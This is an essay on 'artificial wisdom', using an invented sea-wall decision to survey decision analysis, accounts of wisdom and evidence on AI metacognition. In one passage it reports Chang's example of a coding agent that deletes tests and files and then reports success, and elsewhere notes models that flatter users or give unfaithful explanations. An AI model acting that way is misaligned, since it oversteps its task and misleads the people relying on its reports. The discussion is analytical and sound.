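# Artificial wisdom: AI systems that support human judgement about long-run decisions

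## The parts of a decision and why long-run ones are hard

Artificial wisdom can mean either AI systems that themselves reason wisely or the use of AI systems to help people decide more wisely. The second is the main subject here, especially for decisions whose effects last for decades, such as how to fund a pension scheme or how high to build a sea wall. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, a post by the company Elicit based on an October 2025 talk, asks whether people can use today's AI tools to build systems that help humans reason better, and whether they can do it soon enough to matter.

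The phrase "artificial wisdom" predates current chatbots. Goertzel (2008), in *Artificial Wisdom*, wrote that people occasionally suggested the idea to him and that he took it for wordplay until he came to see wisdom as the intelligent use of experience. In the journal *AI and Society*, *The Quest for Artificial Wisdom* (Casacuberta, 2013) proposed a research programme to design computational systems that model at least some aspects of human wisdom. Discussion of whether such systems are possible in principle continued there in 2020. Also that year, Jeste, Lee and Kim, from psychiatry and industrial AI research, argued that "wisdom" describes what society needs from the technology better than "intelligence" does. In the other sense of the term, the wisdom belongs to people. Vallor (2017) advocates this sense in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, arguing that the only acceptable use of AI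 is to support the growth of human wisdom. Both senses appear in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt's announcement of a 2024 contest hosted by the research organisation AI Impacts. It listed unwise human actions and unwise AI actions among the errors that better automated thinking might prevent.

### Six parts

A decision can be divided into six parts: framing the problem, listing the options, forecasting what each option would lead to, valuing those outcomes, choosing, and revising the choice later. This division makes it easier to ask which parts a machine might help with.

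Decision researchers have their own lists of the parts of a decision, which differ mostly in where they begin and end. *Add a Little Structure to Your Decision-Making* (Otto and Lee, 2026) recommends that statisticians use the acronym PrOACT, which stands for problem framing, objectives, alternatives, consequences and tradeoffs. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) lists six elements, the last of which is commitment to action, presumably because an organisation can analyse a question thoroughly and then do nothing. Marcot and colleagues (2012), writing about the management of public forests, also include carrying out the decision, monitoring the results and adapting. These later steps, which PrOACT leaves out, matter a good deal for anything that has to last as long as a forest.

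Thompson's *Structured Decision Making (SDM)*, a one-page teaching sheet, gives the main reason for splitting a decision into parts, which is to separate the science from the values. Oceanographers can estimate how fast the sea will rise but can't settle how much the town's beach is worth, and an argument about sea walls easily confuses the two questions. The sheet also puts objectives before alternatives. A group that starts from its favourite option tends to settle on objectives that favour it.

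### A town and its sea wall

A coastal town has to decide on its flood defences for the next 80 years. The town and its figures are invented. Its council has three options and is considering three speeds of sea-level rise. The table shows the total cost of construction and flood damage over the 80 years, in millions.

| Option | Slow rise | Medium rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wall now | 100 | 100 | 110 |
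| Low wall that can be raised | 50 | 80 | 140 |
| No wall, repair damage | 20 | 120 | 300 |

The high wall costs nearly the same however fast the sea rises. The low wall is much cheaper if the rise is slow, but if it is fast, the town ends up paying 140, 30 more than if it had built the high wall at the start. Building nothing is the cheapest option in the first column and by far the most expensive in the last.

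Since no option is best in every column, the council needs a way to weigh the columns against each other. The standard method is to calculate each option's expected cost by multiplying its cost in each possible future by the probability of that future, then adding up the results.

E[C(*a*)] = Σ p(*s*) × C(*a*, *s*)

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a possible future, p(*s*) is the probability of that future, C(*a*, *s*) is what the option costs in it, and the sum runs over all the futures. Suppose the council's experts give slow, medium and fast rise the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Then:

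- High wall: 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 110 = 101
- Low wall: 0.7 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 140 = 65
- No wall: 0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 120 + 0.1 × 300 = 68

The low wall has the lowest expected cost, by 3 million, but that margin is thin given how rough the probabilities are. Of the 68 million expected cost of building nothing, 30 million comes from a future with a one in ten chance. If the experts moved 0.1 of probability from medium to slow, making the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected cost would be 62 million for the low wall and 58 million for no wall, so building nothing would be the better choice. When experts cannot agree on probabilities at all, other methods compare options by regret or by how well they hold up across many futures.

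The formula rests on a line of theorems that *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* traces from von Neumann and Morgenstern through Savage to Keeney and Raiffa. Roughly, they show that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms of consistency chooses as if by probabilities and utilities, where a utility is a number for how much an outcome matters. Utility need not be proportional to money. A bill of 300 million might bankrupt a town that could pay 100 million, and in that case the worst cell of the table is more than three times as bad as the first. The same article concedes that real decision makers are not necessarily rational, and asks what the point of decision analysis is in that case.

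### What the calculation leaves to the council

A spreadsheet can do the sums once somebody has filled in the table. Most of the difficulty lies in the other parts of the decision.

A decision's frame is the question it is meant to answer. The table assumes that the question is which wall to build, if any. Another council might ask where the town ought to stand in 80 years, and then it could consider moving the lowest streets inland, perhaps with a smaller wall around what remains. A system that computes expected costs perfectly can still be computing them for the wrong question. Goertzel distinguished between solving a crisply defined problem and working out what the problem is. In his example from bioinformatics, finding a rule that diagnoses a disease from a given set of gene measurements is a defined problem, and software already did it better than people when he was writing in 2008.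 Judging which datasets to trust, and how to make them comparable given how each laboratory ran its experiment, took a feel for context that he thought no working AI system had. That assessment is too old to rely on for present systems, but the distinction has held up better.

Someone also has to think of the options. The low wall is in the table because an engineer thought of foundations strong enough to carry a second storey of concrete. Without that idea, the council would be comparing 101 with 68 and would probably build nothing.

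The three probabilities are forecasts, and so is every cost in the table, since the costs depend on future construction prices, storms and how many people will live near the shore. The table also involves valuing, though this is harder to see. It measures everything in money, so the beach that a high wall would destroy counts for nothing unless someone puts a price on it. It adds the costs into a single total, which doesn't show whose basements flood. Even choosing to minimise expected cost is a judgement. A council that dreads bankruptcy might pay extra to rule it out, and arithmetic can't show that this is wrong.

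Revising the choice later requires preparation now. A US Forest Service glossary defines an "adaptive signal" as a reading from a monitoring programme that, at levels planned in advance, makes managers re-evaluate what they are doing and possibly change it. The town could use a tide gauge and require the council to meet to decide whether to raise the wall once the average sea level passes a certain mark. Fixing the mark in advance matters because a council that relies on how worried it feels will usually put the decision off for another year.

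### Why eighty years is harder than eight

All of this applies to short-run choices too. Four things make the long-run ones harder.

Feedback on long-run decisions comes too late to learn from. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred days has a fair idea of how good the forecasts are. The council decides once, and most of its members will die before the result is known. Even then, the result will be weak evidence of whether they decided well, because it depends partly on luck. Otto and Lee argue for this reason that people should judge a decision by the quality of its process. On the probabilities above, a council that builds nothing has a seven in ten chance of seeming to have been right, although the low wall was the better choice. Its successors would then learn the wrong lesson. The experience of other towns that have built walls is of limited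 use, because the seas they faced behaved much as they had in the past. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about decisions on AI itself, where people will face very novel situations and have less experience to draw on.

Some steps cannot be undone, and an adaptive signal helps only with steps that are still available when it arrives. The town can raise a low wall later, but it cannot get back the dunes it buried under a high one. People also build houses behind a high wall, and each decade of building makes it harder to give up the land. Part of the low wall's value is that it leaves some of the decision to people who will know more about the sea than anyone does now. If the sea rises fast, the town pays an extra 30 million for having kept that choice open.

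Many of the people affected cannot take part in the decision. Someone who is thirty at the end of the period will not be born until fifty years into it. The council may care about that person but still has to guess what they would want. It also has to decide how much future damage counts. Economists often discount later costs, shrinking them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 per cent a year, a million in flood damage in year 80 counts as about 94,000 today. The table applies no discount. Neither treatment is neutral, and the people with most at stake have no say in which one the council adopts.

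Values may change in the meantime. Earlier generations drained salt marshes as wasteland, and some of their descendants now pay to restore them. If the town's residents come to care more about the marsh than about the seafront, the figures the council used to value outcomes will be out of date long before the wall needs replacing. Such changes can be for the better, since people sometimes learn that they were wrong about what matters. But anyone planning for 80 years has to assume something about what people will want in year 60. The plan can also influence what they want, since children who grow up behind a high wall may never learn to miss the view it blocks.

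### Tool, adviser, agent

The AI systems now proposed for this kind of work are mostly language models, which also power present chatbots. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. Further training then shapes it to follow instructions and answer questions. It writes by predicting one small piece of text after another, and developers can connect it to search engines, calculators and other software. Rudolf Laine, whose essays won the largest prize among the 90 entries in the 2024 competition, described such models as products of "amortised optimisation". AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* summarises this as solving a problem by applying past data and computation, whereas direct optimisation means searching through the alternatives on the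 spot. People can also use language models for direct optimisation. Laine held that amortised optimisation matters more when the world changes slowly. This is a problem for anyone planning for the end of the century, because a model may have trained on thousands of pages about sea walls and planning disputes, but none from a town in year 80.

What such a system contributes depends heavily on the role people give it, and the same model can fill any of three roles.

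When a council member types in the table and the probabilities, a tool returns 101, 65 and 68. These figures are correct for the question the council asked, even if it should have asked a different one.

An adviser also asks questions, and it leaves the decision to the people it advises. Given the same table, it might ask where the 0.1 for a fast rise came from, whether anyone has put a monetary value on the beach, and why moving the lowest streets is not among the options. Good human analysts already do much the same. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* explains ten social skills that let an analyst act as a consultant on the process of deciding, which suggests that little of the job is calculation. In principle, an adviser can help with most of the parts of a decision that a spreadsheet cannot. But its questions may be poor, and the council may stop thinking for itself once it gets used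 to them.

An agent takes actions itself, so the council might let one watch the tide gauge, commission surveys and sign the contract for raising the wall when the signal comes. That could be quicker than a committee, but it removes the point at which a person could notice a mistake. Cotton-Barratt describes a plan that is smart but not wise as a chain of clever steps, each well chosen to follow the one before, in which the original purpose is lost. An agent would be following such a plan if it kept raising the wall on schedule after most of the people living behind it had moved inland.

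## What wisdom is, in people and in machines

An agent that keeps raising a wall in front of a half-empty town is doing its job well, but most people would call the result unwise. Philosophers and psychologists have long tried to work out what such a plan lacks. Some look at how a person reasons, others at how things turn out or what the person was aiming for.

### Four accounts of wisdom in people

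In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats wisdom about action as a subject of its own. He calls it *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom or prudence, and means by it the trained ability to see what is good to do in a particular case. In *Book 6* he connects it with what is just, noble and good for human beings, then asks what use it is, since knowing what is healthy does not by itself make someone better at living healthily. Part of his reply is that moral virtue and practical wisdom have to work together, because virtue makes a person aim at the right target and practical wisdom finds the right means of reaching it.

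A coastal town councillor with moral virtue cares what happens to the people in the lowest-lying streets. If she also has practical wisdom, she can judge what that concern requires in her town, which she could not learn from a general rule about sea walls. Given the local coastline and the money available, it requires offering to buy their houses before the next big storm.

Psychologists began much more recently to build models of wisdom that they could check against data. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, summarises the main ones. The Berlin model defines wisdom as expertise in important and difficult life matters. This expertise includes knowledge, for instance about human nature, and skill in handling context, uncertainty and the variety of things people value. A retired harbour master with this expertise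 might know that families who swear after a flood that they will leave usually rebuild on the same plot within two years, and that the hotel owner and the shrimp fishermen mean different things by saving the beach.

Robert Sternberg's balance theory puts more weight on what the expertise is for. On this view, wise people use their knowledge and skill toward a common good. They balance their own interests against other people's and society's, and the short term against the long. The council would have to weigh the interests of this year's taxpayers, who pay for the wall, against those of people living there towards the end of the century, who gain most from it. It would also have to consider the village down the coast, whose beach may wash away if the wall stops sand from drifting along the shore. Balancing these interests means counting both a household today and one in year 70, though it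 leaves open how much weight each should get.

In 2020 Igor Grossmann and colleagues, a group of ten leading wisdom researchers, tried to write down what the field agreed on, with input from many others. *Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (Karlan and Allen, 2022) quotes their statement's central definition of wisdom as the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". Metacognition means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, for example by noticing that one doesn't know enough to decide. A councillor uses it when she notices that she has favoured the high wall ever since her own cellar flooded. She might then ask herself what she would advise a different town to do. Karlan and Allen cite studies suggesting that people tend to reason more wisely when they look at a problem as an outsider would.

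Karlan and Allen report that psychologists still disagree about what part morality plays in wisdom, with Sternberg and Grossmann's group among those who differ. They also report disagreement about whether a model of wise reasoning covers wise action. A council, for example, could reason well about a project and then fail to fund it.

### Intelligence, knowledge and efficiency

Several abilities can be mistaken for wisdom, and intelligence is one of them. Suppose a councillor is intelligent enough to work out 80 years of compound interest in her head and to find an arithmetic slip in the engineers' report that everyone else missed. But she treats every doubt about the plan as a sign that the doubter can't count, so nobody tells her that the tide gauge stopped working in March. According to Karlan and Allen, the 2020 consensus group held that wisdom requires some minimum of intelligence, but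 that a higher IQ is not enough to make a person wiser.

People can also have knowledge without wisdom. Karlan and Allen describe a trivia champion who knows a great deal about one historical war but has no wisdom to impart about war in general, or even about that war. Someone like him could help the council with facts, such as the date of a flood.

Instrumental rationality is harder to tell apart from wisdom. It is the ability to choose effective means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Imagine that the town hires a planner and asks him to keep total costs down. He forecasts well, admits what he doesn't know, consults widely and changes his mind when the evidence changes. He correctly calculates that leaving the two lowest streets outside the wall would save 6 million in construction and add only 4 million in expected flood damage, because the houses there are cheap. He plans to leave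 them out for the net saving of 2 million. The tenants have told him what losing their homes would mean to them, and he understood them but doesn't care.

Most people would hesitate to call this man wise, but several definitions of wisdom let him in.

### Problems that calculation can't solve

Johnson and colleagues, a group of eleven psychologists and computer scientists that includes the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, have made the fullest attempt to describe wisdom in terms that could apply to a machine. Grossmann is also one of them, so the article's agreement with the 2020 consensus is not independent support for either. They start with the purpose of wisdom, which they say is to deal with intractable problems, those that analytic techniques such as optimisation can't solve.

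The expected-cost formula, for instance, works only if someone can fill in the whole table and the probabilities. Johnson and colleagues list seven ways a problem can make this impossible or make the calculation too large to finish. The examples on the right apply them to the town.

| Kind of problem | What goes wrong | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable | The values at stake share no common scale | The beach, the churchyard and the tax bill |
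| Transformative | An outcome changes what people want | Families who move inland may stop wanting to live by the sea |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the possible outcomes | Industries that don't exist yet may decide whether the town grows or empties |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results | The track of a particular storm |
| Nonstationary | The underlying process changes over time | Old flood records describe a sea that behaved differently |
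| Out of distribution | The situation is far beyond experience | The sea rises faster than any engineer on the project has dealt with |
| Computationally explosive | Finding the best answer would take infeasible resources | Twenty stretches of wall, each raised or left alone in each of eight decades, allow about 10⁴⁸ plans |

On this account, people manage such problems with two layers of strategy. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself and produce candidate answers. Many of them are heuristics, rules of thumb that use only a small part of the available information, such as "build a metre higher than the worst flood on record". A heuristic can do better than an elaborate calculation, because a calculation that fits past data very closely also fits the chance variation in it, an error that statisticians call overfitting. Another object-level strategy is narrative thinking, which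 uses causal knowledge and analogies to build a story of how things might go, such as one in which the wall goes up, people build behind it, and in forty years the town has twice as much to lose. Formal methods such as the expected-cost table are also object-level strategies, called decision technologies.

These strategies often conflict. The rule about the worst flood favours the high wall, the story about building behind it counts against the high wall, and the table favours the low one. So a person also needs metacognitive strategies, which manage the object-level ones. Johnson and colleagues describe six:

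- Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and doesn't know.
- Scenario flexibility means considering the different ways a situation could unfold.
- Context adaptability means picking out what makes this situation like or unlike others.
- Epistemic deference is willingness to defer to other people's expertise.
- Perspective seeking means drawing on several points of view.
- Viewpoint balancing means recognising and integrating conflicting interests.

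They call the whole group perspectival metacognition, because it involves seeking, weighing and combining different viewpoints on a problem. Other kinds of metacognition, such as checking one's memory or a proof, improve performance on tasks that have a clear right answer, which a dispute about who should live behind a wall lacks.

People use the six strategies for three jobs. The first is seeking inputs, since even a simple rule needs information. The worst-flood rule, for example, is useless if the record goes back only twenty years. The second is resolving conflicts between object-level strategies. The third is checking that outcomes make sense, because a rule that has always worked can give an absurd answer once conditions change, and someone has to notice before acting on it.

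The article's main example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist with a patient whose symptoms she doesn't understand. Her object-level strategies include her own clinical judgement and a risk-scoring algorithm. Intellectual humility lets her recognise that her usual approach doesn't fit this case. She seeks another perspective by asking a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history, which gives her the input she was missing. Now the rule of trusting her own judgement conflicts with the rule of trusting people who know. To resolve the conflict, she uses context adaptability, considering whether something unusual about this patient limits how far her colleague's expertise applies. She then adopts his view, which is epistemic deference.

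Two other characters cover what Daphne's story leaves out. Ron, a political consultant, shows scenario flexibility by imagining that his candidate has already lost the election and considering what might have caused it. Willa advises her children, who are arguing bitterly about money, to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. She would question this advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. This outcome monitoring requires her to balance the children's viewpoints.

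The council's equivalent of the junior colleague might be the man who has run the pumping station for thirty years. He knows which drains back up at high tide, but an internationally respected engineer could easily forget to ask him.

If Daphne's colleague had been wrong, the humility that made her defer would have led her into a mistake, and a council that sought one more perspective every year would never build anything. Johnson and colleagues name the skills that a wise person uses, but they say less about how much of each a given case needs. Working that out takes context adaptability, which is itself one of the skills on their list. To some extent, then, their account describes good judgement without explaining it. Aristotle's account has the same problem, and any account short enough to write down may have it too.

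### The evidence on AI metacognition

Johnson and colleagues believe that perspectival metacognition is the current weak link for wise AI. They acknowledge that language models have some rudimentary metacognition. Models can sort maths problems by the method for solving them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step led in the right direction. In experiments based on neurofeedback, models can monitor and control some of their own internal activations. Adding the question "could you be wrong?" to a prompt can also help, because it leads the model to draw on material from its training data about possible errors and biases.

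However, models often make up an answer when they should admit they don't know, and they are poor at judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. When a user asks a model how it reached an answer, its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

These findings come from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested. The findings are therefore weak evidence about the systems a council could consult in late 2026, and the claim that AI systems are bad at predicting which questions they can answer correctly may be out of date. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, maintains that invented answers, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) and unfaithful explanations have persisted while models became far more capable, but he cites earlier work for this and reports no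 measurements of his own.

Good results from newer models would count against only part of the claim. Most existing tests of metacognition measure calibration. A system is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent are right. Calibration matters to the council, which would like to know whether the 0.1 probability of a fast rise is an informed estimate or a guess. It also matters whether a system will decline to give a number when it has no basis for one. But as Johnson and colleagues point out, calibration tests mostly use well-defined tasks in particular domains. A model could be perfectly calibrated about sea levels and still fail to prompt the council to check whether anyone had spoken to the tenants in the lowest streets.

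### Definitions from people writing about AI

Jordan Arel's series of posts *Artificial Wisdom* offers two definitions. Wisdom may be thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, including errors of omission, or it may be having good goals, both terminal goals, which are wanted for their own sake, and the sub-goals that serve them. By the first definition, a council that builds nothing and loses half the town has made a large error. It is also possible to meet the first definition without meeting the second. Councillors who care only about the value of their own houses might pursue that goal for decades without making a large error.

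The 2024 essay competition also used the error-avoidance definition, which one entrant, Oscar Delaney, thought missed the point. In *Tentatively against making AIs "wise"*, he says the definition brings to mind generals and logistics experts, who reason methodically toward an objective they have already chosen. Delaney instead defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics intuitively, but he doesn't recommend building it into AI systems. According to AI Impacts' summary, he argues that people have to take someone else's intuition on faith, whereas they need to be able to check the justifications that early, highly capable AI systems give for their proposals. He would prefer developers to train careful reasoners.

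In his entry, Rudolf Laine also placed much of wisdom outside explicit reasoning. He proposed that a lot of it comes from amortised optimisation, the stored results of past search. The town might have an old rule against building below the church. No living person worked the rule out. It came from three centuries of houses there washing away. Bradford Saad, a philosopher and one of the judges, wrote that the contrast between stored and on-the-spot search explains much of how wisdom differs from intelligence.

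David Manley, another philosopher on the panel, was not convinced, though he was responding to an earlier draft that made a bolder claim than the published essays. In comments that AI Impacts published, he objects that stored search is present in both wise and unwise cases. One person follows an inherited method of making arrows because she knows generations of arrow-makers have refined it and she is unlikely to do better from scratch, while another, out of superstition, copies whatever his ancestors did. Some inherited ideas also survive only because they spread easily, and do nothing for the people who hold them. Manley thinks the wisest use of tradition involves checking, by reasoning that others can follow, why it deserves trust in the case at hand. For the rule about the church, that would mean asking whether the sea still behaves as it did when the rule developed.

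Manley's objection seems right to me as far as definitions go, and it moves wisdom back towards metacognition.

Thane Ruthenis, who won the second-largest prize, had already defined wisdom as meta-level heuristics that work on object-level ones by predicting what would happen in the real world if someone followed them. This definition is close to the two layers that Johnson and colleagues describe.

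Karlan and Allen define practical wisdom as knowledge, understanding and skill aimed at finding truths about a domain and making better decisions in it. They stress breadth and metacognitive awareness, meaning awareness of one's own limits and those of the environment. One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 to learn from conversations with users. Microsoft withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. The designers may not have known what people post on Twitter, which would be a failure of breadth. Or they may have known but not considered how constant exposure to it would affect the chatbot, which would be a failure of metacognitive awareness. In either case, the designers lacked wisdom, and Karlan and Allen want to cultivate it in everyone who designs, programs or uses such systems.

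Karlan and Allen also take a side in an older dispute. Many philosophers treat wisdom as an ideal that people can approach but never reach, while many psychologists treat it as a set of components that a person can have to different degrees in different areas, such as more in tennis than in politics. The philosopher Jason Swartwood objects that nobody can measure the components of an ability without first explaining what counts as success at it. Karlan and Allen reply that, on the psychologists' view, wisdom is nothing more than the components. This answers the objection, but it means that the choice of components determines what wisdom is, including whether concern for other people is part of it.

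Chang offers the most mechanical of these definitions. He defines intelligence as the pursuit of a given objective, and wisdom as what governs whether and how a system may pursue it. In his example, a user tells a coding agent to clean up a software repository, and the agent deletes the tests along with some inconvenient files and reports success. To prevent such failures, Chang wants a layer above the system that makes three assumptions explicit before the system acts: how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses are irreversible. He writes the central step as a transformation of the objective.

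U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

U is the original objective, H the time horizon, R the set of affected parties, I the irreversible losses, and U′ the objective that the system then pursues. For the town, U might be the lowest total cost over 80 years. U′ might cover a longer period, include the village down the coast, and treat the buried dunes as a loss that no saving can offset. Other parts of the design check whether an action is morally admissible, pass hard conflicts to people, and let people revise the system's values. Chang keeps the results as six separate readings, because in a single total a good reading could offset a terrible one.

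He acknowledges that he gives no formulas for the six readings and no empirical validation. He also leaves T unspecified, so for now the equation works as a checklist.

Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would look far ahead and avoid irreversible losses anyway, because such losses affect its success at almost any goal. He replies with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. If the thesis is true, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. A separate layer wouldn't necessarily supply them either, because somebody still has to decide who counts as an affected party. Chang assigns that decision to "legitimate governance", which he admits can be hard to identify.

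### The skilled but callous planner

The planner who would leave two streets outside the wall gets a different verdict from each kind of definition.

| Account | Mainly about | Is the planner wise? |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | Ends and means together | No, he aims at the wrong target |
| Berlin model | Process and knowledge | Possibly, since he understands what others value |
| Balance theory | Ends | No, he doesn't seek a common good |
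| 2020 consensus | Process, with a moral condition | No |
| Johnson and colleagues | Process | On metacognition alone, probably |
| Arel, avoiding large errors | Outcomes | Only if flooding two streets is not a large error |
| Arel, good goals | Ends | No |
| Delaney | Process and the quality of the resulting views | It depends on what makes a view good |
| Laine | Process, in particular where an idea came from | Possibly |
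| Karlan and Allen | Process | They take no position on how moral wisdom must be |
| Chang | A process for questioning ends | Not if the layer counts the tenants |

The planner has the ability to achieve whatever goal one sets, which Aristotle called by a word usually translated as cleverness. He distinguished it from practical wisdom, which he thought nobody could have without also being good.

He is harder to exclude under the definitions based on process. He is humble about his forecasts, considers many scenarios and defers to the hydrologists. He also seeks out the tenants' perspective, and uses what he learns to announce the plan when they are least able to object. Of the six strategies, only viewpoint balancing might exclude him, depending on what "integrating" conflicting interests means. He does this very well if it only means forming an accurate picture of who wants what. He is excluded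 only if it means letting the tenants' interests change the plan for the tenants' own sake, which is a moral requirement classed as metacognition.

Johnson and colleagues accept that metacognition is not the whole of wisdom and that most models also treat concern for others as central. They suggest why the two might go together. When people deal with the same partners repeatedly, or when third parties care about their reputation, putting the common good first is often the most effective strategy even for someone selfish. This could give the planner a reason to protect the two streets, since the tenants vote and the local newspaper could report on what he does. It gives him much less reason to protect the people who will live there in year 70, who can't vote against him, refuse to work with him or damage his reputation while he is alive.

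## Whether a machine can be wise, and whether an adviser must be

The planner who would leave two streets outside the wall is at least a human being. He has been cold and wet, he can lose his job, and he will grow old like the tenants. All he lacks is concern for them. On a widely held view, an AI system lacks far more than that, and better reasoning would not make up for it. The argument has two premises:

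1. Wisdom requires lived experience, something at stake, or care for how things turn out.
2. AI systems have none of these.

If both are true, AI systems cannot be wise. Sceptics stress different requirements, and a person can meet one without the others. An engineer who has built forty sea walls has experience, but loses nothing if the latest fails after he retires. A couple who bought a house on the seafront last month have a lot at stake but have never seen a flood. A woman who grew up in the town and emigrated still cares what happens to it, though a flood there would not harm her.

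### Experience

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist interviewing a new patient. According to Angus's *Wisdom and Machines* (1979), a review of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum thought he had solved one limited problem, but many people took ELIZA for a general solution. He held that no general solution was possible, because everyday conversation depends too heavily on its context.

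In a passage from the book that Today in Science History reproduces, Weizenbaum writes that a computer's intelligence must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", however great it becomes. He says that no other organism can confront human problems in human terms either, so his requirement is stricter than consciousness, and a dog would fail it. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) notes that he was willing to grant that a computer might develop a sense of itself, and to consider it a kind of animal, but he still didn't want it making human choices.

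Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's page *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is computation, which somebody can eventually program, while choosing comes from judgement, which also draws on factors such as emotion. The local council is deciding when it compares 65 million with 68 million, and choosing when it asks whether to give up two streets. Weizenbaum concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions, even if artificial intelligence turned out to be possible.

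Language models have undermined his view of conversation, because they can converse on almost any subject without having lived through anything. So at least one ability that seemed to depend on sharing in human life doesn't, or doesn't entirely. The same may be true of judgement, but success at conversation doesn't show that it is.

The simplest reply to the claim that wisdom requires experience is that much of what wise people know is second-hand. Nobody on the council has lived through a fast rise in sea level. A sensible councillor makes up for this by reading and asking people who have lived through something similar. A language model has been trained on more accounts of floods than she could read in her life.

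The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares present AI tools to mirrors in her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, and the comparison counts against this reply. A mirror can show a grieving face without feeling grief. Her earlier abstract, *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics*, lists the parts of practical wisdom: general moral understanding, perception of what matters in a given situation, fitting emotion, a sense of perspective, moral imagination, prudent deliberation and moral choice. She writes that artificial agents have none of these, and that the closest they come is a narrow skill in working out means to ends.

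That verdict predates present language models, which make parts of it harder to defend. A model asked about the two streets will usually give a decent account of what the town owes the tenants, which shows either some general moral understanding or a serviceable imitation of it. But a model is limited in what it can perceive of the situation. A good councillor at a public meeting notices that the tenants stopped talking when the planner came in, whereas a model has that information only if somebody types it in. Peschl, Wageneder and Kaiser (2025) similarly object that language models don't engage with the world or resonate with it. They conclude that such systems can be wise only to a very limited extent, which is a weaker claim than Vallor's.

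John Sullins, a philosopher who works on robot ethics, thinks engineers have to try to build practical wisdom into machines regardless. In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, he describes it as a skill in handling the ethics of social situations, which most people can acquire but only through practice. The skill lets an agent quickly pick an appropriate action from the vast number available at any moment. He argues that without it, the project of bringing robots into daily life will fail. If he is right that practical wisdom is a skill, experience may matter because it provides practice, and a robot can practise. In *Competent Ethical Reasoning in Robots* (2023), he suggests starting with inner dialogue, since talking a problem over with themselves helps people bring its important features to mind.

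One difficulty with this is that a robot can look skilled because its designers described the skill too thinly. Hasselberger and Lott (2023), in *Where lies the grail?*, complain that many prominent discussions of AI rely on sketchy and one-sided ideas of human abilities such as common sense. The other difficulty is feedback. A robot serving tea gets it within seconds, but a council planning a sea wall gets it too late to learn from. This is true whether people or robots do the planning, so if practical wisdom about 80-year decisions requires practice with quick feedback, neither has it.

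Groff and Symons (2023) choose Aristotle's account of moral agency over those of Kant, Hume and others because full moral virtue, as he describes it, cannot be straightforwardly treated as an algorithm. This is a strong objection to any plan to write practical wisdom down as rules, but its implications for systems that learn from examples are less clear. Developers do not program a language model's manners line by line, although the trained model still runs as a computation.

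### Stakes

Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes two kinds of intelligence in *Reckoning and Judgment*, a lecture on the themes of his 2019 book. Reckoning is the calculating rationality that computers excel at. Judgement is dispassionate deliberation that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. He expects reckoning systems to change the world, but sees nothing in AI "as currently conceived" that comes close to judgement.

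Brian Cantwell Smith counts an AI system as reckoning even if it learns from examples. Philosophy Now's review of his book, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that learns to recognise cats from millions of photographs. No single pixel has any obvious connection to cats, and the system succeeds by combining a huge number of weak correlations in a few steps. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher John Haugeland, Smith holds that such systems don't "give a damn" and have nothing at stake if an answer is wrong.

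Taken literally, though, having something to lose is an odd requirement for good judgement. Courts make judges step aside from cases they have an interest in. The councillor whose cellar flooded has more at stake than her colleagues, and they have reason to discount her enthusiasm for the high wall. Smith also calls judgement dispassionate. His requirement makes more sense if it means commitment. A person with judgement holds herself responsible for understanding the world accurately, and it bothers her when the model doesn't match the beach.

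Smith's earlier work helps explain why this might matter for long-run decisions. According to *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (drossbucket, 2022), he places representation in a "middle distance" between direct causal contact with a thing and total irrelevance. Water pushes up the float in a tide gauge, but the town in year 70 of a councillor's plan can't push on anything today. If she wants the plan to be about that town and not just about figures, she has to keep checking that the figures still stand for streets and people.

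Engineers might try to give an AI system an artificial stake. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward, so in a sense it has something to gain and lose. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, a prize-winning entry in the 2024 essay competition, Jacob Sparks grants that this resembles moral motivation, since the reward is not up to the system and drives what it does. But a system with a specified reward can't step back and ask whether it should maximise that reward, so an artificial stake of this kind would make the town's planner very determined but no better at questioning its goal.

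### Care and the choice of ends

Some developers now try directly to train models that care. The Prindle Institute quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. In it, Anthropic favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and defines good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply them. This is evidence of what the company wants, but it doesn't show whether training has produced care or only the behaviour of someone who cares. The model's own statements can't settle that question, because training shapes them too.

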